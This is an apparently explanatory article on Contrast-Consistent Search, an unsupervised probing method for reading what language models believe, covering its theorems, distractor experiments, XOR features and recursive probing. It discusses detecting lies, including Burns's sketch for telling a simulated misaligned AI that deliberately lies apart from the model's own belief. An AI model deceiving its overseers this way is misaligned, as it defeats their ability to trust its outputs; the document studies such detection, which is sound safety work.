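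Normalisation should have prevented this. It makes both groups average zero along every direction, so a linear probe cannot put all the plain statements on one side and all the negated ones on the other. A nonlinear probe still can, because two groups with the same average may be spread out differently. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter account of the same work, therefore limits the failure of normalisation to the neural-network probes. It also reports that linear probes had losses of 0.002 to 0.004 and accuracies of 53 to 56 per cent. These results matter more because CCS normally uses linear probes. The linear probes had also learned something consistent and confident that had little to do with truth, though nobody identified what it was.

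The experiments show that CCS can reach a very low loss in a real model while its accuracy stays close to chance. They are weaker evidence that CCS could not have found truth in LLaMA 30B. The researchers read only the last layer and two others near the end, and probes trained with labels did little better on negated facts, so the activations at those layers may not have held a usable judgement about negated sentences. A commenter on the shorter account reported that the best labelled probe for a later model, Llama 3.3 70B, was at layer 22 of 80.

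Levinstein and Herrmann's contrast pairs also differed from those of Burns and colleagues, which end in opposite answers. Levinstein and Herrmann read the activations at the end of each sentence, but a statement about the earth and its negation both end in "sun" and differ only earlier in the sentence. With pairs that did end in opposite answers, Schouten and Bloem's CCS probes were almost perfect on simple facts in a smaller Llama model. Levinstein and Herrmann accepted that a better normalisation might help, but they were pessimistic because of the conceptual argument, which they repeated in the journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025).

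### Theorem 1: a perfect loss for any feature

Farquhar and colleagues extended the claim from some properties to all of them. Let h be any feature that gives each question a value of 1 or 0, such as the result of a coin toss or whether the question mentions an animal. They proved (Theorem 1) that some probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and answers every question with its value of h.

The proof is to write the probe down. On the "Yes" text let p⁺ = h, and on the "No" text let p⁻ = 1 − h. Substituting these into the two penalties gives

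Consistency loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

Confidence loss = (the smaller of h and 1 − h)² = 0

The confidence loss is zero because h is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers is always 0. CCS takes its answer from the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is

(h + 1 − (1 − h))/2 = h

Here are four questions with two probes, one that reports the right answer and one that reports whether the question mentions an animal.

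| Question | Right answer | Truth probe: p⁺, p⁻ | Animal probe: p⁺, p⁻ | Loss of each probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Are spiders insects? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is seven an even number? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The truth probe gets all four questions right and the animal probe gets two, but both have a loss of zero. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort four questions into "Yes" and "No", and each has a probe with zero loss. For 600 questions there are 2⁶⁰⁰ ways, and the loss can't be used to choose among them.

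The negation detector in LLaMA is a special case of this construction, with h equal to 1 for every pair. "True and commonly believed" also fits, because the theorem's probe can apply a different rule to the negated text. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only approach zero loss, but outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 already give a loss of 0.0001.

### Theorem 2: the same loss for any classifier

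Theorem 2 shows that, for unrestricted probes, the truth has no advantage even at imperfect losses. This answers a possible defense of CCS, that real probes never reach a perfect loss and the truth might still have an advantage at realistic ones. The proof takes any probe and any target classification of the questions. Where the probe's answer matches the target, its outputs stay the same. Where it doesn't, p⁺ is replaced with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The new probe has the same loss as the old one and gives the target answer to every question, barring exact ties at 0.5.

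To see why the consistency loss stays the same, note that it is the square of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1. After the replacement this quantity becomes

(1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1 = −(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)

Only the sign has changed, and squaring removes it. The averaged prediction changes from v to 1 − v, which reverses the answer.

The proof does not work with the original confidence loss, which is biased towards low outputs. Replacing outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.8 would cut the total loss from 0.05 to 0.02. The symmetrical version that Farquhar and colleagues used is the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Both pairs of outputs give the same four values, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, so for each pair the confidence loss is 0.01 and the total loss is 0.02.

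Going back to the original loss would not solve the problem. Swapping the two outputs, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.2 and 0.9, also reverses the answer, but it leaves the original loss unchanged because both of its penalties treat p⁺ and p⁻ alike. Applying this swap to the right selection of questions can therefore produce any classification. The underlying weakness is that CCS scores each contrast pair separately, so reversing one answer doesn't affect the loss for any other question.

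### What a linear probe can express

The probes in these theorems can be any function, including a lookup table with an entry for every question. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that a linear probe might be unable to express these functions, and that training might not find them.

A linear probe can still sort its training questions in many ways. To reproduce a given sorting, its weights must give one text in each pair a high score and the other a low score, which makes two conditions per question. If there are more activations than conditions, some set of weights will nearly always satisfy them all. GPT-J, one of the models in the 2022 study, has 4,096 activations for each token at each layer. A training set of 600 questions imposes 1,200 conditions, so a linear probe could match almost any sorting of those questions. It would do this by memorising them, and its answers to new questions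 would be close to guesses.

For a linear probe to report a feature on new questions, the model must have computed a combination of that feature and the answer. Suppose that mentioning an animal adds one fixed amount to the activations and that ending in "Yes" adds another. Normalisation removes the contribution of "Yes", and the contribution of the animal feature is identical in both texts of a pair, so every linear probe gives p⁺ = p⁻ and cannot report the feature. To report it, the probe needs a direction for the combination, one that puts animal questions ending in "Yes" on the same side as other questions ending in "No".

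One would expect a model to compute this combination for truth, since whether "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true depends on how the answer fits the question. It is hard to see why a model would combine the answer with the mere mention of an animal. This is the best defence of CCS against the theorems, because it implies that far fewer alternatives to truth are available to a linear probe than to a lookup table. But models do compute some combinations with no obvious use. In the DeepMind experiments, linear probes picked up a random word that the researchers had added to the prompts.

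More flexible probes lose part of this protection, as the negation detectors in LLaMA show. Burns reported that small neural-network probes performed about as well as linear ones in preliminary tests, but less reliably.

### A parallel in learning from unlabelled images

Farquhar and colleagues compared their theorems to a 2019 result by Francesco Locatello and colleagues about disentangled representations. A disentangled representation describes each image by a few numbers, each corresponding to one underlying factor, such as size or brightness. Researchers would like to learn such representations from the images alone.

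A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose size and brightness, written a and b, vary independently, and each follows the standard bell curve. Now define two mixtures of them:

c = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2

The mixtures c and d are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve, although neither is a size or a brightness. A model that describes images by c and d can fit the data exactly as well as one that uses a and b, so more unlabelled images will not show which description is right.

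With CCS, too, many solutions score equally well and the researcher wants only one of them. A disentanglement method learns from raw data, while CCS works on a trained network, whose features narrow the choice. In both cases, though, the choice among the remaining solutions must come from inductive bias, which is a method's tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the objective equally well. For CCS, this bias could depend on the prompt, the optimiser and the model. Farquhar and colleagues saw no robust argument that any of these would lead the probe to knowledge.

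### Would simplicity favour truth?

Defenders can accept all of this and argue that the bias favours the truth. In late 2022, a commenter discussing the method with Burns argued that if a model represents truth linearly, reading it off is far simpler than calculating answers designed to look true. A method restricted to simple probes should therefore find the truth first. The commenter added that probes trained with labels rely on much the same assumption when researchers penalise complexity. On this view, how simply a model represents truth would matter more than whether anyone supplies labels.

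Neither Burns nor the commenter thought the assumption was certain. The commenter gave better than even odds that reporting the truth would remain the simpler strategy, at least for some time past human level. Burns put the chance at 75 to 80 per cent, but most of that depended on being able to make the assumption true by prompting the model suitably or adjusting its training. He expected future models to represent truth much as the models of 2022 represented the sentiment of a review. The commenter was less sure why a model would have a simple representation of claims that no person can check.

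This reply is already a large concession, because if simplicity selects the truth, consistency does not. The evidence then has to concern how models represent things, and some of that evidence supports the reply. At the full-stop token, where PCA had failed, Schouten and Bloem's CCS probes still found a single direction that gave mostly right answers.

However, a linear representation is not always enough for label-free methods to succeed. On a task of sorting texts by topic, Farquhar and colleagues found that every label-free method scored close to chance with T5, while a linear probe trained with labels could do the task. They inferred that the information was linear but perhaps not salient enough for the label-free methods to find. They tested the labelled probe on its training questions, though, so some of its success may be memorisation. The LLaMA results also pose a problem for the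 reply. Labelled probes trained on plain sentences scored below chance on negated ones, but they should have transferred if the late layers held one simple truth feature covering both.

The reply also relies on too favourable a comparison, because it only compares truth with answers calculated to look true, which are much more complicated. A probe may instead detect whether a sentence contains "not", or a stray word at the end, and these features are at least as simple as truth. The tests by Canavan and colleagues suggest that such features are still a problem in newer models, although the commenter had expected stricter consistency checks to remove them.

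### Would stricter rules leave only the truth?

Burns similarly described his broader aim as combining enough label-free properties that only the truth would satisfy all of them. The two theorems do not rule this out, because they depend on CCS scoring each pair separately. The proofs would no longer hold if a rule connected different questions.

The statements "Cats are mammals", "Paris is in Spain", and "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" can be marked true or false in eight ways if no rule connects them. If the third must be true exactly when the first two are both true, four ways remain.

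| Cats are mammals | Paris is in Spain | Both |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| True | False | False |
| False | True | False |
| False | False | False |

The correct marking is in the second row. The rule excludes its reverse, in which "Cats are mammals" is false and the other two statements are true, so it settles which group of answers is true. But three wrong markings also satisfy the rule. In general, n logically unrelated statements can be marked in 2ⁿ ways, and each marking extends consistently to every compound built with "and", "or" and "not". Each describes a way the world could have been, so logic alone cannot show which is correct.

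Stricter rules can still eliminate particular rivals. Majority belief, which passes the negation test, can fail the rule for "and". Suppose one person believes both A and B, a second believes only A, and a third believes only B. A and B each have majority support, but only one of the three people believes "A and B".

The negation detector, which marks a sentence as true when it contains no negation, is harder to exclude. "A and B" contains no negation exactly when neither part does, so the detector obeys the rule for "and". It breaks the rule for "or", because it marks "A or not B" as false even though it marks A as true. Adding only the rule for "and" would therefore not have excluded the feature that misled the probes in LLaMA.

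Adding consistency rules helps mostly because the features other than knowledge that still satisfy them are more complicated. A feature that handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly must follow the logic of a sentence, which a detector of a single word cannot do. Together with a preference for simple probes, extra rules are a reasonable way to rule out crude distractors. They do not help rule out the beliefs of another coherent thinker whom the model can simulate.

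Stricter rules can also miss a model's knowledge, because they identify it only if it satisfies them. If a model evaluates plain statements well but handles negation poorly, as LLaMA 30B may have done judging by the labelled probes, then strict enough rules would rule out its judgements along with the distractors.

All of these rules concern only the pattern of a probe's outputs. Levinstein and Herrmann drew on a different test from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses it in its task, and it can be wrong. They illustrated the condition about use with an investor whose uncle always gets the direction of stock prices wrong. The investor forecasts well by reversing the uncle's predictions. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not his beliefs, because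 he buys shares according to his original predictions. A probe could likewise extract accurate answers from activations that the model uses in some other way. Checking for this would require studying what the network does with a feature, which consistency losses don't measure.

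## What do the probes find in practice?

A probe can achieve a perfect CCS loss by detecting any feature, so only experiments can show which features the probes detect in real models. Farquhar and colleagues ran most of these experiments, using Chinchilla, T5 and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. Each experiment compared an ordinary prompt with modified ones that differed only in their wording. The researchers trained CCS, PCA, k-means and a probe given the correct labels on every version, using 50 random seeds for each method. For CCS, the seed sets the initial weights. When a modified prompt contained a distractor, they scored each probe against both the correct answers and the distractor.

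### A random word after the answer

The simplest distractor was a word with no connection to the task. Each text gave a film review and then described its sentiment as positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. Both texts in a contrast pair got the same word, so it gave no clue about which was true.

All three label-free methods classified the reviews accurately on Chinchilla with the ordinary prompt, but adding the extra word reduced their accuracy on sentiment to about 50 per cent, which is chance. PCA and k-means instead sorted the reviews by whether they ended in "Banana" or "Shed". Many of the 50 CCS probes also matched the extra word every time, but others seemed to follow neither the word nor the sentiment.

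Vikrant Varma, one of the paper's lead authors, said in a podcast interview with Filan (2024) that the team had looked at which examples these odd probes grouped together but could not work out what the probes were detecting. He thought that the CCS loss has many local minima, meaning sets of weights that no small change can improve, and that training settles in one near its starting point. Keeping the probe with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, would probably not have helped here, because Varma thought the probes with lower losses were the ones that had found the extra word.

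On BoolQ, the yes-or-no questions about short passages, the pattern was similar, although accuracy was not high even with the ordinary prompt. On DBpedia, where the task was to choose a text's topic from two options, PCA and k-means still gave mostly right answers on Chinchilla, but only because the activations varied most with which option was right and second most with the extra word. CCS was less reliable on this task, finding the topic in some runs and the extra word in others.

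Distractions affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other two models, and the researchers suspected this was because of its extra training. Some of its CCS probes still detected the extra word.

The model's activations still encoded sentiment when the extra word was present. A probe trained with labels could classify the reviews, though some of its success may again be memorisation. The researchers also plotted Chinchilla's activations along the three directions of greatest variation. The texts formed large groups according to the extra word, and within these they separated less sharply by sentiment. The label-free methods found the larger difference, which was the extra word, instead of the sentiment.

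### How a probe can detect the extra word

This result looks impossible at first, because both texts in a pair end in the same word. A probe that only detects "Banana" would give both texts the same output, so CCS should reject that probe.

But the exclusive-or (XOR) of two facts, "the extra word is Banana" and "the attached answer is negative", also reveals the word and passes the test. The XOR is 1 when exactly one of the facts holds, and 0 otherwise.

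| Extra word | Attached answer | XOR | XOR after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Positive | 1 | +0.5 |
| Banana | Negative | 0 | −0.5 |
| Shed | Positive | 0 | −0.5 |
| Shed | Negative | 1 | +0.5 |

A probe that outputs this XOR gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every "Banana" review, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every "Shed" review, so both losses are zero. CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which comes to 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed", so it sorts the reviews by the extra word. Theorem 1 constructs this same probe when the arbitrary feature is "Banana".

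The last column of the table shows why normalisation doesn't help. Half of the "positive" texts have an XOR of 1 and half have an XOR of 0, so subtracting their average of 0.5 leaves the two halves one unit apart. The same happens with the "negative" texts. A direction that records only the attached answer has the same value in every "positive" text, so subtracting the average leaves zero for all of them.

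A stricter normalisation might remove the XOR, but it could easily remove the truth as well, because truth has the same structure here. A text is true when the attached answer matches the review, which is the XOR of "the review is positive" and "the attached answer is negative". Rohin Shah, another of the paper's authors, made this point when readers asked about the result, and did not see how more normalisation could fix the problem without breaking the method. (A later method called Cluster-norm tries to do it by normalising groups of similar texts separately.)

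### Do models really represent such combinations?

A linear probe cannot compute an XOR from the two separate facts. Suppose it gives "Banana" a weight u and "negative" a weight v, and adds a constant c. To match the table, the scores for "Banana, positive" (u + c) and "Shed, negative" (v + c) must be above zero, and the scores for "Banana, negative" (u + v + c) and "Shed, positive" (c) must be below zero. But each pair adds up to u + v + 2c, which can't be both positive and negative. So a linear probe can detect the XOR only if the model has already computed it.

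Sam Marks, who studies how language models represent true and false statements, found this hard to believe. There was no obvious reason for a model to combine a stray word with the answer before it. Marks also thought that if models did this generally, linear probes should work much worse than they do. Suppose someone trains a probe to detect feature A on texts where another feature B is always absent. In those texts A and "A XOR B" are identical, so training may well produce a probe direction that mixes them equally. In new texts where B is always present, the two are opposites, and such a probe would be right only half the time. But in practice, probes often work reasonably well on new kinds of text.

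Shah replied that such combinations could be useful to a model. With A, B and their XOR available, later layers can compute any yes-or-no function of A and B by simple addition. Such a combination is particularly useful after a statement followed by "Yes" or "No". Shah did not claim that models compute every possible XOR. Shah also expected the simple features to be more salient than the combinations, so a probe trained on A would rely mostly on A itself and could still work on new texts.

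Marks set out to prove Shah wrong but conceded in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) that Shah had been right. Marks gave Llama-2-13B true and false statements about where cities are, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. A linear probe trained with labels could detect the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" almost perfectly in statements it had not seen, even though this XOR has no apparent use. The probe could still do so after Marks normalised the statements with and without "not" separately, much as CCS does with its two answers. Random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed" gave a similar result.

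The baseline for accuracy on an XOR should be 75 per cent rather than 50, because a linear probe can detect whether at least one of two facts holds, and this agrees with the XOR in three of the four cases. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, accuracy on the XOR no longer beat this baseline. This suggests that the effect depends on what the model learned in training, although Varma had told Filan that a randomly initialised network might plausibly show it too.

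The effect is not universal either. One person trying to reproduce it on a different model got over 90 per cent accuracy on each of the two features but at most 75 per cent on their XOR. Another found that Pythia-70m, a far smaller model, beat the baseline only in its last layer and at one stage of its training.

A model does not have to compute an XOR deliberately for a probe to find one. If two facts a and b each have the value 0 or 1, then

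a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b)

A linear probe can add and subtract, so it can get the XOR from any model that represents a, b and "a AND b". Other partial interactions between the two facts can work the same way. One commenter on Marks's post suggested that these interactions arise as interference, when a model processes both facts with some of the same components and each slightly changes how the other appears.

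Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, studied a small case in which a network learns only the AND. The network had 100 yes-or-no inputs, three of which were on at a time, and learned to report for every pair whether both were on. It used every internal unit for every pair. With different weights, the same units also give the XOR, although nobody trained the network to compute it. In Newgas's simplified numerical example, the weights needed to read an XOR are roughly twice as large as those needed to read a single input, so the XOR signal is fainter.

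That fits what Marks saw in Llama-2-13B. The presence of "not" lay along the direction of greatest variation, and the presence of "Alice" lay along the third direction. Their XOR was visible only from about the sixth direction onwards. So it seems odd that the XOR in the DeepMind experiment was salient enough for the probe to find it instead of the review's sentiment.

Contrast pairs probably explain much of this. The difference between two paired texts leaves out whatever they share, including the review and the extra word, and normalisation removes the attached answer. This leaves mostly combinations of the answer with something else, such as the sentiment or the extra word. A combination that is faint in the raw activations can therefore be the largest thing left in the differences. Varma told Filan that another reason is that Chinchilla had been trained only to predict text, and an unexpected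 word can lead such a model to predict more text about bananas, for example, and make less use of the review.

### Alice's opinions

The second experiment added somebody's opinion to each film review, which is more realistic than adding the word "Banana". The prompt introduced a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. A sentence after each review gave Alice's opinion, which was positive for a random half of the reviews and negative for the rest. The text then ended with another speaker's view, "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

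On Chinchilla, the CCS, PCA and k-means probes all predicted Alice's opinion and failed to classify the reviews. This time the CCS probes mostly agreed. The result did not depend on the layer, and the results on T5 were similar. On T5-FLAN-XXL, a single mention of Alice's opinion had little effect, but the probes usually predicted her opinion when the prompt repeated it several times.

The probes may have found a model of Alice's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues conceded that a simpler explanation fits the results equally well. The word "positive" or "negative" appears twice near the end of each text, first as Alice's view and then as the attached answer. A probe could give the same results by detecting whether the two words match. The experiment shows that the methods missed the sentiment of the reviews, but not that they found somebody's belief.

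Varma raised another possibility with Filan. The prompt encourages the model to continue with Alice's answer, so the probe may detect which word the model predicts next. That would still count against CCS, whose main attraction was that it might recover the truth when a model's outputs are misleading.

The third experiment avoided the problem of matching words by leaving Alice's answer to the test question out of the text. It used the topic task, with three worked examples before each question. In the ordinary version, Alice answers all three correctly. In the modified version, she identifies an album correctly but gives the wrong answer for two companies, and the text explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company". To predict her next answer, a model has to recognise whether the new text is about a company and take into account that she avoids that answer.

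Half of the test texts were about companies, and the rest covered thirteen other topics. The researchers used only the other topics to decide which of a probe's two groups counted as right, so a probe that followed Alice would do well on those topics and badly on companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes did this. They differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

PCA and k-means did better, with high accuracy on both companies and the other topics. The researchers still did not consider them safe, because under the modified prompt the activations formed four groups, which a method could divide either by the right topic or by Alice's answer. T5-FLAN-XXL gave accurate results with both prompts, but its activations were also grouped into companies and other topics. The researchers thought it was partly luck that the right answer was more salient than this other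 grouping.

The right answer in this experiment is debatable. The test text ends by stating that Alice says "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". For a company text, the prompt implies that this statement is true when it names the wrong topic. On that reading, the probes that tracked Alice's answers had found the truth of the final sentence, and the others had found the topic of the text. This makes it less clear that the first group failed, but someone using CCS without labels would still get one kind of probe or the other more or less at random, with no obvious way to tell which.

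The team also looked for a case where CCS clearly found the beliefs of a real group. They wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping to find a probe that made the same mistakes, but the probes they got were inconsistent and had low accuracy. This left them less confident that CCS can find other people's beliefs, though most of the team still put the chance at 90 to 95 per cent, and one member put it at 75 per cent. The experiments with Alice are therefore the closest they came to direct evidence that CCS can find a simulated person's beliefs instead of the truth, and only the third of those experiments is hard to explain by matching words.

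### Three ways to ask the same question

The fourth experiment had no planted distractor. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which people often hold misconceptions. Each text contained a question and a proposed answer, and then asked whether the answer was true. Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts that a researcher might reasonably choose:

- The plain prompt gave only the question and the proposed answer.
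- The "literal" prompt first gave instructions to read each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths.
- The "professor" prompt presented the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith.

On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with the literal and professor prompts, especially for PCA and k-means. The literal prompt helped without mentioning a professor, so the improvement did not come from the model imitating an expert. Results were less regular on the other models. Accuracy on T5 was mostly close to chance with every prompt, and on T5-FLAN-XXL the clearest gain was for k-means with the professor prompt.

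The 2022 paper had warned that CCS works only if the model evaluates whether the text is true, and the longer prompts may have made Chinchilla do this more often. The plots of its activations fit that explanation, since true and false answers did not form separate groups with the plain prompt but began to separate with the others. The researchers therefore went too far in arguing that an instruction to read questions literally shouldn't matter if these methods detected what a model knows.

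Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to use the method without labels. The researchers knew which prompt was best because they could check the answers. On questions that nobody can check, a user would have to guess, because the CCS loss offers no principled way to choose a prompt. Using several wordings at once, as Burns and colleagues did, may not solve this. It made little difference overall when the researchers tried it on the other datasets.

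### Suffixes that carry no information

Roger's experiments in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* show that CCS can fail even when the same suffix is added to every example. The suffix can't act as a distractor the way "Banana" and "Shed" did, because it doesn't divide the examples into groups. Roger tested whether CCS could still find the truth of a statement when the answer was no longer the last thing in the text. He again used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, on datasets that probes trained with labels could solve.

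The added text did not affect the results on UnifiedQA. On GPT-J's last layer, adding a full stop made no difference, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate in some cases. A labelled probe on the same layer was as accurate as before, so the layer still contained the information that CCS failed to recover.

When Roger took the activations from eight layers earlier in GPT-J, the suffixes did less damage. He suggested that GPT-J builds up abstract information over its 28 layers and then uses it to predict the next token. Information that does not help with that prediction may have faded by the last layer. After "Yes" or "No", the truth of the answer may still affect what comes next, but after "Mark for this question:" the model is about to predict a mark. In UnifiedQA, the encoder's last layer passes information to the decoder, so there is less reason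 for information about the truth to fade there. This explanation was speculative, and Roger could not explain why labelled probes still did so well on GPT-J's last layer.

He advised using CCS on intermediate layers. In a comment, Burns called this a helpful finding and noted that intermediate layers had also done better in his own tests with misleading prompts. But the advice does not protect against distractors that vary between examples. The DeepMind team read Chinchilla's activations at layer 30 of 80, and the probes followed Alice's stated opinion at every layer the team tried.

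### Were the distractors too artificial?

The obvious objection to the first three experiments is that the researchers planted the distractors and chose ones that were easy to find. "Banana" and "Shed" also split the examples in half, which makes a distractor as salient as possible. A yes-or-no feature present in a share s of the examples has a variance of s(1 − s), which is 0.25 for a word that appears in half of them and 0.0475, less than a fifth as much, for one that appears in 5 per cent. PCA finds the direction of greatest variance, so an occasional odd word is much less likely to distort its result.

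The choice of models is another weakness. Chinchilla had not been trained to follow instructions, and Varma told Filan that he expected models with that training to be harder to distract in this way. The results on T5-FLAN-XXL support his expectation, although the distraction worked when Alice's opinion was repeated. The evidence is no longer limited to these older models, since *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reports similar failures with more realistic distractors.

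The DeepMind researchers answered the objection by pointing out that real datasets contain patterns that nobody planted or noticed. If every question in a set began with either "What" or "Why", for example, a probe could sort them by that word. Their own experiments contained one such unplanned pattern. On T5, with the ordinary version of the topic task, CCS got about 60 per cent of the other topics right and did much better on companies. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the probes had mostly learned to tell whether a text was about a company. Half of the texts were about companies, and so were two of the three worked examples in the ordinary prompt, which probably made this feature more salient. The researchers had included the ordinary prompt only for comparison, not to distract the probes. They noticed the problem because they had labels and had scored the two kinds of text separately.

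## Could the model's own belief be picked out from a short list of candidates?

Burns had addressed much of this criticism before most of it appeared. In late 2022 he wrote that CCS, as it stood, probably would not find what a much stronger model believes, because such a model would also represent other truth-like features, such as what a person would say. He saw CCS as a way to produce candidates. If a model has only a few truth-like features, researchers could find them all and then use a little more information to choose the right one. On this view, CCS can sometimes find the wrong feature without harm, as long as the list is short and includes the model's belief.

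### Four hypotheses and a few bits

The plan depends on four hypotheses about a future language model that knows more than people do.

1. The model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features. Burns thought it would often help a model to work out whether a statement is true, and whether a person would think so. It would rarely help to work out whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, unless the prompt asked about him.
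2. Researchers can find all of these features. They could run CCS once, run it again while requiring the new probe to be uncorrelated with the first, and carry on in the same way.
3. One of the features is whether the statement is actually true.
4. Researchers can choose between the features without labels.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so each bit can halve the list. Burns usually imagined one to three bits remaining at the last step, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. He thought even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would not be very different.

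His argument for the third hypothesis starts from a prompt that contains several very hard questions with their correct answers, which the model can work out but no person can. A model that predicts text well should predict a correct answer to the next question too, and to do so it has to represent whether statements are true.

One reader objected that representing the truth might not help a model that already represents what the most accurate human authors would say. Burns agreed that this was likely in many settings, but not when the prompt contains answers that no human author could have given. He was more worried that a model might have knowledge that is not connected to sentences. MuZero, a program that plays board games better than any person, does not represent what it has learned in words. If a language model never computes whether a given sentence is true, the list of candidates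 will not contain its belief, and extra bits of information cannot pick it out.

### Two ways to choose

Burns sketched a method for the simplest case, in which the list contains only two features, one for what a person would say and one for what the model believes. Researchers would tell them apart, without any labels, by testing both on questions that no person can answer. The feature for human opinion should give a probability near 0.5, while the feature for the model's belief should give a confident answer.

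A commenter replied that people are often confident when they are wrong, for instance when someone has deceived them. Burns answered that researchers choose the questions, so they can pick ones that people have no opinion on. The commenter accepted that this might work. But CCS's confidence loss would tend to hide the uncertainty that this approach relies on. Training the probe on easier questions might not avoid this, since CCS probes were often overconfident on new questions too.

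Another reader suggested comparing how logically consistent the candidates are. The reader argued that a strong model should have removed more contradictions from its own beliefs than from the views it imitates, because keeping an imaginary view coherent takes extra work. The feature that most reliably marks Q as true whenever it marks both P and "P implies Q" as true would then be the model's own. The DeepMind researchers doubted that a very capable system would be coherent. They noted that even approximately coherent probabilities take a great deal of computation, and suspected that a dangerously capable system would be easier to build than a mostly coherent one.

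Burns also considered a harder case, in which the model represents what a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its developers' goals, would say. This simulated AI may know as much as the model does, so it would be just as confident on questions that people cannot answer. Suppose researchers have found one feature that represents the model's belief and another that represents the simulated AI's statements, but do not know which is which. The simulated AI is lying exactly when the two disagree. Burns guessed that a simulation of deliberate lying must keep track of its lies. If so, the disagreements should be easier to predict from the liar's internal representations than from the honest ones, and researchers could measure the difference.

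He called this a very rough sketch. Both sets of representations are in the same network, so researchers would have to separate them before making the comparison. The method also works only for deliberate lies, because if the model simulates somebody who is sincerely mistaken, there are no lies to keep track of.

### Counting the candidates

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger tested whether the list is short by running recursive CCS, a procedure he credits to Nora Belrose, on UnifiedQA and GPT-J. He trained CCS probes one at a time for 20 rounds, requiring each new probe's direction to be orthogonal (at right angles) to those of all earlier probes, so that none could reuse an earlier direction.

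With a probe trained on all the datasets together, accuracy on UnifiedQA went from 92 per cent to 91 in the second round, when it should have collapsed if the model had a single truth-like direction. Accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds, so there were at least 20 mutually orthogonal probes of similar accuracy. However, CCS runs with different random seeds found roughly the same direction. Roger considered their cosine similarities large for a space of 1,024 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.03.

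Choosing one item from a list of 20 takes fewer than five bits, but Roger concluded that at least 20 were needed. He had found that combinations of these probes often worked well too, once he adjusted their scale and constant. If each of the 20 directions can be either included or left out, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and it takes 20 bits to specify one. That is far more than the one to three bits Burns had imagined. (Roger had tested the combinations with older code and did not include those results in the post.)

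Another of his experiments seems to support the opposite conclusion. He subtracted the average activation of one class of texts, true or false, from that of the other, which gives a single direction between the centres of the two classes. When he removed that direction from the activations, the accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels fell to about 50 per cent. That single direction therefore contained all the information that a linear probe could use, although CCS had not found it.

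A theorem explains the collapse. Removing the difference between the averages leaves both classes with the same average. *LEACE* (2023), a paper by Belrose and colleagues on erasing concepts from activations, proves that a linear predictor then cannot achieve a lower loss than a constant guess under any convex loss, including the standard one for training linear probes. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Marks and Max Tegmark, uses the same theorem to explain why the difference between class averages is a natural choice of truth direction. The theorem is about loss, so accuracy can still be above chance if a few extreme points pull the averages together while most points remain easy to separate. That evidently did not happen on Roger's datasets.

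### One feature from many angles

Burns thought the 20 probes might all be detecting the same thing. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with many dimensions, many flat boundaries can separate them. He took the collapse after removing the difference between averages as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature.

Roger gave a simple example in the discussion. Put every true text at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and every false text at (−1, −1, …, −1). With three coordinates, it works like this:

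| Activations | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1, 1) | (−1, −1, −1) |
| First coordinate removed | (0, 1, 1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| Difference between averages removed | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Each coordinate separates the texts perfectly, and the coordinates are orthogonal. Removing one leaves the others intact, so recursive CCS could find a new perfect probe in every round. Removing the difference between averages puts all the texts at the same point. With 20 coordinates, the example reproduces both of Roger's results, yet all 20 probes agree on every question.

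The inference to 20 bits is therefore invalid. It counts directions, but someone who wants answers only has to choose between probes that answer differently. In the example, the probes all give the same answers, so no choice is needed. Accuracy alone cannot show how close the real probes came to this. Two probes that are each right 91 per cent of the time could agree on every question or disagree on as many as 18 per cent. Burns asked whether the probes made meaningfully different predictions, which is the right thing to measure.

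His answer is weaker for unfamiliar questions. Suppose a new kind of question produces activations at (1, 1, −1). The first two coordinates give one answer and the third gives the other, although all three agreed on every earlier question. Probes that amount to one feature on questions people can check may disagree on questions people can't check, which are the ones Burns wanted the method for.

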